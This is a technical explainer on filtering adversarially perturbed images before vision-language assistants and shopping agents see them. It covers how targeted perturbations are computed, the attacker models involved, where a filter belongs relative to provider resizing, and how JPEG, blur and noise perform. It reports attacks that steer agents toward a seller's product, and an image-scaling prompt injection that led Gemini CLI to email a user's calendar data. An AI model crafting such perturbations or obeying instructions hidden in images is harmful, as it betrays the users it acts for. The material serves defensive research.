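# Filtering adversarially perturbed images before a multimodal assistant sees them: purification, detection and their limits

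## What a perturbed image does to an assistant, and what a filter can do about it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. Assistants that accept photographs or screenshots run on VLMs, and so do agents, which are programs that turn the model's answers into actions such as clicking a link or filling a shopping basket. Like earlier computer vision models, VLMs can be fooled by an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image's pixels that an attacker computes to make the model misdescribe the image while people still recognize it. A filter cleans or flags incoming images before they reach the model.

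Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a jacket. The agent opens a page with five jackets from five sellers, takes a screenshot and picks one. One seller has perturbed the photo of their own jacket but can't change anything else, such as the page's code, the competing photos or the jacket's place in the grid. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) tested four open-weight models in a mock webshop of this sort. The agents picked the perturbed product in 83.7% of runs, compared with 20.7% when its photo was clean. The clean rate is close to the 20% expected by chance with five products, although the agents consistently favored some products and hardly ever chose others.

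### From the screenshot to the click

The agent's software first decodes the image file into pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. It then fits the pixels to what the model accepts, which varies by model family. Gemma-3 resizes every image to one fixed size, and any resolution beyond that size is lost, as *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) points out. Qwen2.5-VL works at or near the image's own resolution. Other models use tiling. In the scheme that *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes, the software cuts the image into squares of, say, 448 by 448 pixels, and the model encodes each square separately before joining the results. A language model receives a picture as units called image tokens, and the choice of method affects how many tokens a large image produces. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), Zhao, Dang and colleagues ran 26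 models on images from 224 pixels up to 8K. The token count grew substantially with image size in the Qwen family and changed little in the InternVL family.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model made up of a vision encoder, a small merging network and a large language model. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) traces an image's path through the newer Qwen3.8. The encoder divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of transformer blocks lets the patches exchange information. The merging network then combines each two-by-two group of patches into one image token, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. The language model takes in these tokens with the user's request and generates its answer one token at a time, and the agent's software turns the answer into a click.

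The seller controls only a small share of the image tokens in a shop page. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the token count in Qwen3-VL as height times width, divided by 16 × 16 × 4. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested filters on shop pages of 960 by 540 pixels, each with five product photos of 176 by 176. By that formula, each page comes to about 506 tokens and one photo to about 30, or 6% of the page. A strong, visible perturbation of that one photo steered the unfiltered agent to the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages.

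The encoder also discards a lot of visual information. When the AllSpark Team fed it fine striped patterns, then the same patterns with light and dark swapped, the resulting image tokens were nearly identical. Adversarial perturbations evidently survive this loss, probably because the attacker computes them through an encoder of the same kind, so the search finds patterns that the encoder passes on.

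### How an attacker finds a perturbation, and what 8/255 means

Write *x* for the image, δ for the perturbation and *F* for the model. The attacker also needs a loss *L*, a number that is small when the model is likely to give a particular answer. The survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, sets out the two standard goals:

- untargeted: choose δ to maximize *L*(*F*(*x* + δ), correct answer)
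- targeted: choose δ to minimize *L*(*F*(*x* + δ), attacker's answer)

In both cases, no entry of δ may exceed a budget ε in absolute value. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer. The seller needs a targeted attack, because a wrong choice that benefits a competitor doesn't help the seller.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The attacker moves each value one small step in that direction, pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget, and repeats. In symbols, a targeted step is

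*x* ← clip(*x* − α · sign(∇*L*)),

where α is the step size and "clip" is the pulling back. Hundreds or thousands of repetitions are normal. Seip and Hein's seller does not know where on the page the photo will land, so they averaged the gradient over all five grid positions and kept swapping the competing products. Anyone testing a filter for such an agent should do the same, because a perturbation that works in only one layout makes the filter look better than it is.

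A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move each color value by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128. Each change is very small, but the attacker can change all 92,928 color values in a photo of 176 by 176 pixels.

Much smaller budgets can be enough. CLIP matches images with captions, and many VLMs have reused its image encoder. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, report that a budget of 1/255 reduces CLIP's accuracy on a set of pet photographs from 87.4% to 1.0%. Changing how a model reads text can require a larger budget. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, needed 32/255 to make models misread medicine boxes with prominent lettering. Lin and colleagues went up to 64/255 on product photos, and two annotators still classified the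 perturbed products at least as accurately as the clean ones. A budget of 8/255 does not guarantee that the perturbation is invisible. Seip and Hein expect people to notice nothing or to think the photo is a poor one, while Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even 4/255 can leave visible traces in a high-resolution image.

### Why filter at the image

Whatever the seller's goal, the changed pixels must pass through the vision encoder to affect the language model. Several results from 2026 suggest that most of the damage happens in the encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an attack that targets only the encoder and needs no gradient from the language model. Zhang and colleagues likewise push the encoder's output for one picture toward its output for another, so the model answers as if it had been shown the second picture.

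*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares the image features of attacked pictures with those of the clean originals in LLaVA, an open VLM built on CLIP, just before the language model receives them. Their average cosine similarity was 0.53, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Adding random noise to the attacked pictures raised it to 0.71 and recovered much of the lost performance, so a crude change to the pixels partly undid the damage before the features reached the language model.

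Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) are less encouraging in *Corrupted but Correct*. They infer that pixel-level defenses are likely to be insufficient, because the decisive step comes later, in the language model. They perturbed 200 photographs so that Qwen2.5-VL-7B would caption them "A coconut." and tracked the target word's rank in the vocabulary through the model's layers. At the encoder's output, the word had risen 5,724 places for the images where the attack eventually worked and 3,619 places for those where it failed. By the language model's last layer, it was still 3,754 places above its rank for the clean picture where the attack worked, but 1,580 places below that rank where it failed.

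That inference seems too strong. If the encoder's output shifts similarly whether or not the attack succeeds, a filter will struggle to predict which perturbed images will do harm. But a filter that removes the perturbation doesn't need to predict this, because it leaves the language model with nothing to amplify or suppress. The experiment also covers only one model and one target caption. Another of its measurements, a word rank of exactly 3,488 for all 200 photographs, attacked or clean, suggests that the model was ignoring the photographs.

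Filtering the image also has practical advantages. Monitoring the agent's behavior would not help much in the shop, because the user asked it to buy a jacket. An image filter also needs no access to the model's weights, so a company can put one in front of a model it rents. The main alternative is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the vision encoder on perturbed images until they no longer mislead it. Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA such an encoder and trained the whole model further. Its average question-answering accuracy under their strongest 8/255 attack rose from zero to 30.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 54.5% to 49.4%.

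Filters either clean every image or flag some. Cleaning filters include transformations, which are operations that need little compute, such as JPEG compression or resizing, and purifiers, which rebuild the image with a generative model, usually a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise). A detector leaves the image unchanged and decides whether to flag or block it. Cleaning slightly alters every photo in the shop, including those from honest sellers, while a detector sometimes blocks an honest seller. Readable text placed in an image, such as "Choose this product" written across the jacket, is a different problem, and cleaning the pixels does not remove it.

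### Attackers who know more and less

Any claim that a filter works depends on what the attacker knew, and there are two things to know: the model and the filter.

An *unaware attacker* may know everything about the VLM, including its weights, but does not know that a filter is placed before it, or which one. This attacker is the easiest to defend against and the most common in published tests. Lin and colleagues call this setting "grey-box", while Malik and colleagues call it "black-box" even though their attacker has the model's weights and gradients.

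In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it against another whose internals they can't access. Most commercial assistants face this kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on public CLIP models and tested them on products current in the spring of 2026. In one test, they perturbed a photo of a $50 watch to bring its encoding closer to a Rolex's. Every model they tested had preferred a $440 Casio to the $50 watch before the change, and every one recommended the $50 watch after it. In another test, they perturbed eight historical photographs toward the phrase "fake news", and the attack's success rate ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for a Gemini 3 model.

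Seip and Hein's perturbed products, by contrast, stayed within a few points of the clean baseline on GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and an older CLIP-based attack they ran for comparison had no effect even on the open models. Differences between the attacks partly reconcile these results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who make one object pass for another and chose their image pairs by hand. Seip and Hein draw the model's attention to a product without changing what it appears to be, which depends much more on the inner workings of a particular model. On present evidence, an operator of a closed model should probably worry more about misidentified products than about manipulated attention. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies a merchant who also computes perturbations on open models, in this case to make agents ignore the user's price limit, but it assumes that the merchant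 knows the page layout, which a real seller may not.

An *adaptive attacker* knows the filter and computes the perturbation to survive it, typically by taking the gradient through the filter and model together. If the filter is a detector, the attacker also has to keep it from flagging the image. It would be unwise to assume that attackers will stay unaware of the filter. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers can try out variants through a programming interface or a private account before using one in a real attack. Anyone who does this against the finished product is also testing against its filter, even if they don't know it is there.

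### Measuring a filter

Four measures recur in the literature.

- *Clean cost* is the accuracy lost on ordinary, unattacked images when the filter is on, in percentage points.
- *Robust accuracy* is accuracy on attacked images with the filter on.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.
- *False positive rate* is the share of ordinary images that a detector wrongly flags.

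Robust accuracy and attack success rate don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can give a wrong answer that isn't the one the attacker wanted. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed photos of ten celebrities so that models would mistake them for one another, Grok 4.2 named the intended person in 54.4% of cases but failed to name the real one in 95.6%. The attack success rate also needs a baseline, because an agent choosing at random among five products will pick the attacker's a fifth of the time. The chance of a false positive grows with the number of images. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of unperturbed photos and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one photo on about 5% of pages with five unperturbed photos.

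The easiest mistake is to look only at robust accuracy. The figures below are invented and describe an agent that has to find the requested product among five.

| Filter | Accuracy on ordinary pages | Clean cost (points) | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0 | 15% | 80% |
| Light cleaning | 91% | 3 | 60% | 25% |
| Heavy cleaning | 68% | 26 | 63% | 8% |
| Gray box over every photo | 20% | 74 | 20% | 20% |

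Heavy cleaning gives the highest robust accuracy and the lowest attack success rate, but it also makes the agent choose the wrong product on nearly a third of ordinary pages, which no shop would accept. The gray box makes the agent useless, yet it scores better than no filter on both attack measures, and its attack success rate is lower than that of light cleaning. Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice when they blanked out the photo of the requested product and their agent's accuracy dropped to 21%, about what guessing would give.

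The same problem appears in real data. Fu and Zhang compare two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, TeCoA and FARE, on photographs of flowers. TeCoA has the higher robust accuracy, 21.9% against 17.1%. But on clean photographs, where the original CLIP scores 65.5%, TeCoA loses 28.7 points and FARE loses 17.5, so it is far from obvious that TeCoA is the better choice.

To address this, Lin and colleagues first measure how much a purifier degrades performance on ordinary images. They then set each rival filter to the strongest level that degrades performance no more than that, and compare robust accuracy at those settings. With 60 attacked pages, their 95% interval around a robust accuracy of 85% runs from 76.7% to 92.5%, so a lead of a few points in a test of that size could easily be noise.

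## Where to put the filter, and what the pipeline already does to images

An image can reach an assistant as a user's upload, in a file or email the assistant retrieves, in a web page a browser loads, or in a screenshot an agent captures. On most of these routes, software resizes, converts or redraws the image before the model receives it. A filter that runs before the last of those steps checks different pixels from the ones the model receives.

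### The four routes

When a user uploads an image, the application has the original file, so a filter can examine it at full size and link it to an account. The account holder may not be the attacker, since people upload pictures they found elsewhere. The filter has no information about how the model provider will later shrink the image.

Some applications send only the image's web address. The provider's service then fetches the image, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes, so a filter in the application has nothing to inspect. Checking a downloaded copy before passing on the address doesn't help much, because the attacker's server can give the filter one image and the provider another. It is safer to download the image once, filter it and send the result.

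Images inside documents are harder to filter. A mailbox filter can process an attached photo directly, but a PDF page may combine several pictures with text and drawn shapes, and the model receives the whole rendered page. Anthropic's service converts PDF pages to images at dimensions the developer doesn't control. A developer who wants to filter those pages has to render them first, filter the results, and submit them as ordinary images.

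A filter between the network and the browser receives each photo as the seller supplied it. In the previous section's webshop, it could identify each photo's seller and reuse its result when another shopper loads the same photo. It would not have access to the size at which the browser draws the photo, anything the page lays over it, or any image that a script assembles in the browser.

A screenshot contains all of that, but it mixes pixels from the sellers, the shop and the browser without marking who supplied which. An agent that operates a whole desktop may receive only screenshots.

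### Source photos or the screenshot

In Lin and colleagues' shop pages, the five product photos cover 30% of the area, so a purifier that cleans only the photos has far fewer pixels to process and leaves prices and buttons unchanged. Cleaning the whole screenshot could damage small text. It also repeats work, because an agent usually takes a new screenshot after each action and many of the same photos are still in view. A detector that averages its score over the whole page could easily miss a single perturbed photo, because the photo takes up so little of the page.

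A filter applied to the source photo may not check the same pixels the model will see. Suppose a seller's file is 1,000 pixels wide and the shop displays it at 176. If the browser averages evenly, each displayed pixel blends about 32 pixels of the file. A detector run on the file may then flag a perturbation that shrinking would have removed, or pass a file whose content changes when it is shrunk.

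An agent with access to the page's structure can avoid most of this by taking the screenshot first and filtering only the rectangles that hold pictures. The filter then works on the pixels as drawn, and the prices stay sharp. The list of rectangles has to include backgrounds and script-drawn graphics, or an attacker will hide perturbations there. If the agent lacks that access, it has to filter the whole screenshot. Checking source photos as well is probably worthwhile for a shop that serves the same photos thousands of times, but it shouldn't be the only check.

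### What the providers do to an image

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all document how they fit images to their models, but in very different detail. The guides are undated but recent, since OpenAI's guide to image inputs covers GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's *Vision* uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples, and Google's *Media resolution* covers Gemini 4. The table applies their rules to two common screen sizes. OpenAI's patches are 32 pixels wide and Anthropic's are 28.

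| Model and setting | Limit | 1920 × 1080 screenshot | 3840 × 2160 screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default or "original" | 65,535 px per side; rejects images above 30,000 patches | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 65,535 px per side and 2,500 patches | Unchanged | About 2100 × 1180 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 512 px | 512 × 288 | 512 × 288 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 px long edge and 4,784 patches | Unchanged | 2576 × 1449 |
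| Other Claude models | 1,568 px long edge and 1,568 patches | 1456 × 819 | 1456 × 819 |
| Gemini 4 and Gemini 3, default | About 1,120 image tokens | No pixel size given | No pixel size given |

The detail setting can matter as much as the model. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, GPT-5.6 rejects a 6000 by 6000 pixel image at "original" detail. At "high" detail, the service shrinks the same image to 2,500 patches, or 1600 by 1600 pixels, so each new pixel replaces about 14 old ones.

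Anthropic gives developers the most help in reproducing its resizing. It publishes code that computes the final size, and explains that the service then pads the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28 pixels. Google gives token caps, from 280 at the lowest setting to 2,240 at the highest. Google's *Image understanding*, an undated page whose code samples refer to an interface revision of May 20, 2026, adds a tiling rule. An image with both sides at or below 384 pixels counts as 258 tokens, and the service cuts a larger one into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels that count as 258 tokens each. The page's example image is 960 by 540, the same size as Lin and colleagues' shop pages. The service divides it into six crops on a 360-pixel grid and presumably enlarges them to tile size.

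Even Anthropic's code gives only the dimensions. None of these guides specifies the resampling method, which determines how old pixels combine into new ones. A developer who lets the provider shrink images therefore can't compute exactly what the model receives. The guides also contain little about re-encoding. Anthropic mentions format conversion and orientation correction without details, and uses only the first frame of an animated image. A filter that ignores a phone photo's orientation tag may check the image sideways.

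The companies say they do this for cost and speed. Google describes its setting as a way to balance quality against latency and cost. Anthropic notes that shrinking images caps the token bill. On Claude Opus 5.5, a thousand images of 1000 by 1000 pixels cost about $5.18, and a thousand 4K images, which hit the cap, cost about $19.14. None of the guides presents resizing as a defense.

### When resizing weakens a perturbation by accident

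Shrinking an image can still act as a filter. Suppose the service halves an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two square of pixels. If the attacker changed the four pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8, the changes cancel. If the attacker raised all four by 8, the new pixel is also 8 too high. If the four changes of 8 had random signs, the new pixel would typically be off by 4. So shrinking removes fine-grained perturbations and leaves smooth ones, and it removes more as the image gets smaller.

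For most screenshots this protection is small or absent. An older Claude model reduces a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to 1456 by 819, so each new pixel draws on only about 1.7 old ones. A 960 by 540 page keeps its original size under every OpenAI and Claude setting in the table except OpenAI's "low". Newer models also shrink images less. GPT-4o reduces the shorter side of a large image to 768 pixels, while GPT-5.4 by default allows up to 2,048 pixels on the longer side and 2,500 patches. GPT-6 Astra by default keeps nearly everything. These changes help an agent read small text and click in the right place, but they let more of a perturbation through.

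An attacker can also prepare for resizing, either by accounting for it when computing the perturbation or by supplying an image small enough not to be resized. Zhang and colleagues' perturbed watch photo changed the recommendations of commercial products despite whatever resizing those products applied. Readable text is even harder to remove by resizing. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested instructions placed in images against GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed them in 47%, 47% and 85% of cases. None of the defenses tested, including heavy JPEG compression and halving the resolution before restoring it, brought the rate near zero on all three models. The next section covers compression and resizing as deliberate defenses against perturbations.

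### When shrinking an image reveals text

Resizing can also create an attack. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, presented images that looked harmless at the full size the user saw but displayed written instructions once the software had shrunk them for the model.

In the main demonstration, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which the researchers had connected to the automation service Zapier. The hidden text was an instruction to send the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address, and the model did so without asking for confirmation. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the agent product Genspark. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture while the model worked from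 the small one.

Neither Trail of Bits' post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a reply from Google or Genspark. The user wasn't asked to confirm the email because the standard Zapier configuration that the researchers used had turned on a setting that skips confirmation. Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI* lists that setting as off by default. With it off, the user could have stopped the email, but the model would still have read text that the user couldn't see.

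The weakness is older than VLMs. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) used scaling to make image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent misclassify pictures, even though the services kept their scaling methods secret. Secrecy seems to offer no more protection now, since *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87% to 91% against VLMs with about 12 to 16 queries per attack and no inside knowledge.

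Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, offer a remedy that they say prevents every variant of the attack. It follows from the cause, which Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, summarize. Most scaling algorithms ignore many of the pixels in a large image or give them very little weight. The simplest method, nearest neighbor, keeps one pixel in 16 when it shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height. A few altered pixels can then control the whole small image while hardly showing in the large one. *Adversarial Preprocessing* proposes two ways out:

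- Area scaling averages all the pixels that fall within each new one, with equal weight. An attacker then has to change so much of the large image that people notice.
- Reconstruction replaces the pixels that the scaling algorithm relies on with values estimated from their neighbors. To get around it, the attacker has to alter the neighbors too, which again shows.

Trail of Bits advises against looking for the least vulnerable scaling algorithm. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. Where shrinking is unavoidable, it says the product should show the user what the model will receive, and text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. This advice is sound but limited, and it doesn't justify keeping a bad algorithm. The three methods it discusses (nearest neighbor, bilinear and bicubic) don't include area scaling,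 whose main drawback is some extra computing time. A preview is also useless when an agent works unattended, and it won't help a user spot a perturbation made to be inconspicuous.

Area scaling stops attacks that depend on the scaler skipping pixels, but an image can hide text in other ways. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to work instructions into the coarse structure of textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. The models did not report the text at 512 by 512 pixels, but often did at 64 by 64. Averaging preserves the text because it is part of the coarse structure. The attack succeeded on 68% of images without a defense and on 67% with area scaling, and blurring, JPEG compression and random masking did no better.

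The danger is limited to severe shrinking. Averaged over four commercial models, the success rate was 58.75% at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 and 6.85% at 224. None of the settings in the table above, except possibly Gemini's, would shrink a 512-pixel square, so this is more likely to happen with a small thumbnail on a web page. When Zhao and colleagues put the images into pages that two web agents navigated, the agents noticed the hidden text more often than with comparison images (68% against 37% for Gemini 3 Flash). But they took a related action in only about 4% of runs, against about 2% with the comparison images.

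For images like these, comparing sizes works better than choosing a scaling method. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, ScaleGuard, that reads the image at 512 pixels and at nine smaller sizes, and rejects it if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attackers retrained once against the detector, their success rate was 42.5% without it and 15.0% with it. It rejected none of the 70 ordinary images in the first test, but with so small a sample, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 4%. Reading each image ten times would also require a lot of computation for an agent that takes a screenshot at every step.

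Quiring, Müller and Rieck's detectors look for the traces that the older kind of attack leaves in the full-size file. They caught 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. When the attacker changed only a small area, detectors that search for regular patterns in the image's frequencies caught 90%, and detectors that compare pixels caught at least 75%. An adaptive attacker defeated the frequency detectors but not the pixel comparison, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both.

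### Rules for placement

The filter should inspect the exact pixels that the model receives. A company that runs its own model can put the filter directly before the vision encoder, after all resizing. A company that uses a provider's model has to resize images itself and make sure the provider doesn't resize them again. Anthropic's "oversized_image" option rejects images that the service would otherwise shrink. Anthropic also automatically rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use and browser-use tools. Its stated reason is that resizing shifts the coordinates at which an agent clicks, but the option works equally well for a filter. GPT-6 Astra's "original" detail setting has nearly the same effect. Google's guides don't give enough information to be certain that a filter checks the same pixels Gemini receives, so developers should treat the filter's result as applying to an image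 similar to the one the model received.

The order of resizing and filtering should be fixed, and the same for every image:

1. Fetch the file, decode it and correct its orientation.
2. Run any check for scaling attacks here, because it needs the full-size image.
3. Shrink the image with area scaling to the size the model accepts.
4. Run the purifier or the perturbation detector on the result.
5. Send that result in a lossless format such as PNG, with the provider's resizing turned off where possible.

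Filtering before shrinking would leave the final image unchecked, and saving the cleaned image as a JPEG would change its pixels again after the check. Some purifiers work only at a fixed image size, which adds another resizing step. In that case, any detector should run on both the purifier's input and its output.

The operator should log the file as it arrived, the pixels that went to the model, the filter's verdict and the settings in force. An investigator needs both images because the original may look normal even when the final image misled the agent, and the final image alone doesn't show whether the attacker or the pipeline put the text there. The log should include the settings because they can change without anyone touching the filter. Anthropic warns, for example, that switching to a model with a different size limit can quietly bring resizing back. If storage is short, the original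 and the software version are enough to rebuild the final image, provided that every step is deterministic. If a purifier adds random noise, the log must also record the random seed.

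## Compression, resizing and noise: the cheap transformations and why they fail against informed attackers

Once an image has reached its final size, the simplest filter is a transformation such as JPEG compression or a slight blur. Researchers first tried transformations between 2016 and 2018 on image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list, and papers on VLMs still test the same operations. These transformations often work well on perturbations computed without accounting for them, but an attacker who does account for them recovers much of the perturbation's effect, and on classifiers sometimes all of it.

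### How JPEG erases a perturbation, and how it can enlarge one

JPEG makes files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. The encoder works in four steps:

1. It separates brightness from color and usually stores the color at a lower resolution.
2. It divides each of these layers into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. It rewrites each block as 64 frequency coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from an even tone through broad ripples to a fine checkerboard.
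4. It divides each coefficient by a fixed number, the quantization step, and rounds the result to a whole number.

To display the picture, the decoder multiplies each whole number by its step and turns the coefficients back into pixels. Most of the loss comes from the rounding. The table shows what happens to a coefficient of 35 when the step is 16.

| Coefficient | Divided by 16 | Rounded | Value after decoding |
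|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (clean) | 2.19 | 2 | 32 |
| 39 (perturbed by +4) | 2.44 | 2 | 32 |
| 41 (perturbed by +6) | 2.56 | 3 | 48 |

JPEG completely erases the +4 perturbation. It enlarges the +6 perturbation to +16, because the coefficient crosses the rounding boundary at 40 and decodes to 48 instead of the clean picture's 32.

The outcome therefore depends on the size of the perturbation relative to the rounding steps. If an attacker randomly adds or subtracts 8 from every pixel of a gray block, a typical coefficient also changes by about 8. At quality 75 out of 100, the usual JPEG encoder uses brightness steps ranging from 5 for some of the broadest patterns to 61 for some of the finest. A change of 8 always crosses a rounding boundary when the step is 5, but seldom does when the step is 61. With a budget of 1/255, the attacker can change each pixel by only 1, so a typical coefficient also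 changes by about 1 and most coefficients round to the same number as before.

Early results fit this arithmetic. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, measured the probability a classifier gave to the label it had originally ranked first. The average was about 0.6 on clean pictures. A perturbation of 1/255 lowered it to below 0.15, and compression at quality 75 raised it again to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression hardly helped.

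They also tested whether any change of the same size would work. They shuffled the pixel changes that JPEG had made to each attacked picture into random positions and added those instead. The pictures still fooled the classifier, and the average probability fell even further, so the benefit depends on where JPEG makes its changes as well as on their size. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of the gain to the loss of fine, high-frequency detail. It also found that JPEG2000, a later format, protected a classifier better than JPEG, especially at high compression.

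### Fewer colors, blur, noise and random resizing

*Bit-depth reduction* rounds pixel values. A color channel normally has 8 bits, or 256 levels. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, cut this to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels about 36 steps apart. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move a red value of 120 anywhere between 112 and 128. The filter rounds everything from 112 to 127 to 109, so nearly all these changes vanish. But it rounds 128 to 146, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 37. At this budget, the attacker can push 44% of the 256 possible values across a rounding boundary. Using so few levels also turns smooth shading in ordinary photos into visible bands.

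*Blur* replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood, so it removes fine patterns and leaves broad ones, much as shrinking does. A stronger blur removes much more of a fine pattern. Suppose the attacker adds a checkerboard of +8 and −8. A Gaussian blur over 3 by 3 pixels with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces it to about ±2.6, and one with a standard deviation of 1.0 reduces it to less than ±0.1. Neither blur affects a perturbation that raises a whole region by 8.

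*Added noise* leaves the perturbation in place but moves the image away from the precise combination of pixel values the attacker found. It relies on networks tolerating random changes far better than computed ones of the same size, because random changes tend to cancel out. But enough noise will also hide the product.

*Random resizing with padding* changes where the perturbation falls. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged pictures of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 and placed each at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible versions of one picture, and the attacker can't know in advance which one the classifier will receive. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.7 to 2.7 points across four networks. Against two attacks that refine the perturbation over many steps, the filter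 raised accuracy from below 1% to at least 96.9%. It was less effective against a cruder single-step attack at 10/255, where the three networks without adversarial training reached only 46% to 71%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to many-step attacks fitting the original network too closely to carry over to a shifted picture. An agent that uses this filter also has to convert its click coordinates back to the original page.

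Guo and colleagues went further and argued that a good filter should be random and contain steps without a usable gradient. Their attackers had the classifier's weights but did not know about the filter. Averaging the classifier's answers over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40% to 60% of attacked pictures, against an expected maximum of 76%. Two more elaborate methods reached 30% to 40%. One drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the smoothest picture that fits the rest, and the other rebuilds the picture from a library of a million small patches taken from clean images.

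### Results on agents when the attacker ignores the filter

Adversarial perturbations can be fragile, as Seip and Hein's webshop attack shows. They applied several transformations to the perturbed product photos, which had a perturbation budget of 8/255, and measured the percentage of runs in which each of four agents still picked the attacker's product. One of the agents, EvoCUA, was trained specifically to operate computers. With clean photos, each agent picked the product in about 20% to 22% of runs.

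| Transformation | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 82.5 | 97.7 | 75.4 |
| Brightness lowered by 15 steps | 89.3 | 78.0 | 97.5 | 73.4 |
| Noise, standard deviation 2/255 | 83.5 | 60.5 | 94.9 | 66.2 |
| Noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 20.6 | 24.4 | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| Blur, standard deviation 0.5 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Blur, standard deviation 1.0 | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.3 | 29.8 |
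| JPEG, quality 90 | 26.3 | 24.8 | 28.3 | 32.4 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 27.5 |

JPEG compression at quality 75 returns three of the four agents to roughly chance. Darkening the image by 15 steps, nearly twice the attacker's budget, has almost no effect because it leaves the pattern of the perturbation intact.

Seip and Hein are reluctant to call any of this a defense, partly because the transformations that work change some pixels by far more than 8 steps, up to about 101 for JPEG at quality 75. This objection seems weak, because the 8-step budget exists to keep the attacker's change inconspicuous, and a defender has no need to hide anything. The defender needs to know whether the agent still does its job on ordinary pages, which Seip and Hein leave as an open question.

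Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, measured how each filter affected both attacks and accuracy on clean images. They applied each filter to every product image on a page and used an attack budget of 16/255. They kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly with clean images, so clean accuracy without a filter is 100% by construction.

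| Filter | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Blur with a radius of 1 pixel | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Random noise of at most 8/255 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Random noise of at most 16/255 | 45.7% | 58.5% |

These results are much worse for the defender. JPEG compression lowers performance on clean tasks by 10.7 points and still lets three quarters of the attacks through. Blur doesn't reduce clean performance, but it stops few attacks. Only the strong noise cuts the attack success rate by half, and it makes the agent fail on four clean tasks in ten. Part of that apparent protection is probably because the agent can no longer make out the products.

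The same JPEG setting nearly eliminated one attack but had little effect on the other. The perturbation budget is an obvious possible explanation, since Han and colleagues allowed twice as large a change, and a larger change pushes more coefficients across a rounding boundary. The point at which the filters were applied may also matter. Han and colleagues describe their filters as cleaning uploaded pictures, so if the browser shrank those pictures afterwards, a blur one pixel wide in the file covered less than a pixel on the page. Whatever the cause, the result for one attack does not establish how well JPEG works in general.

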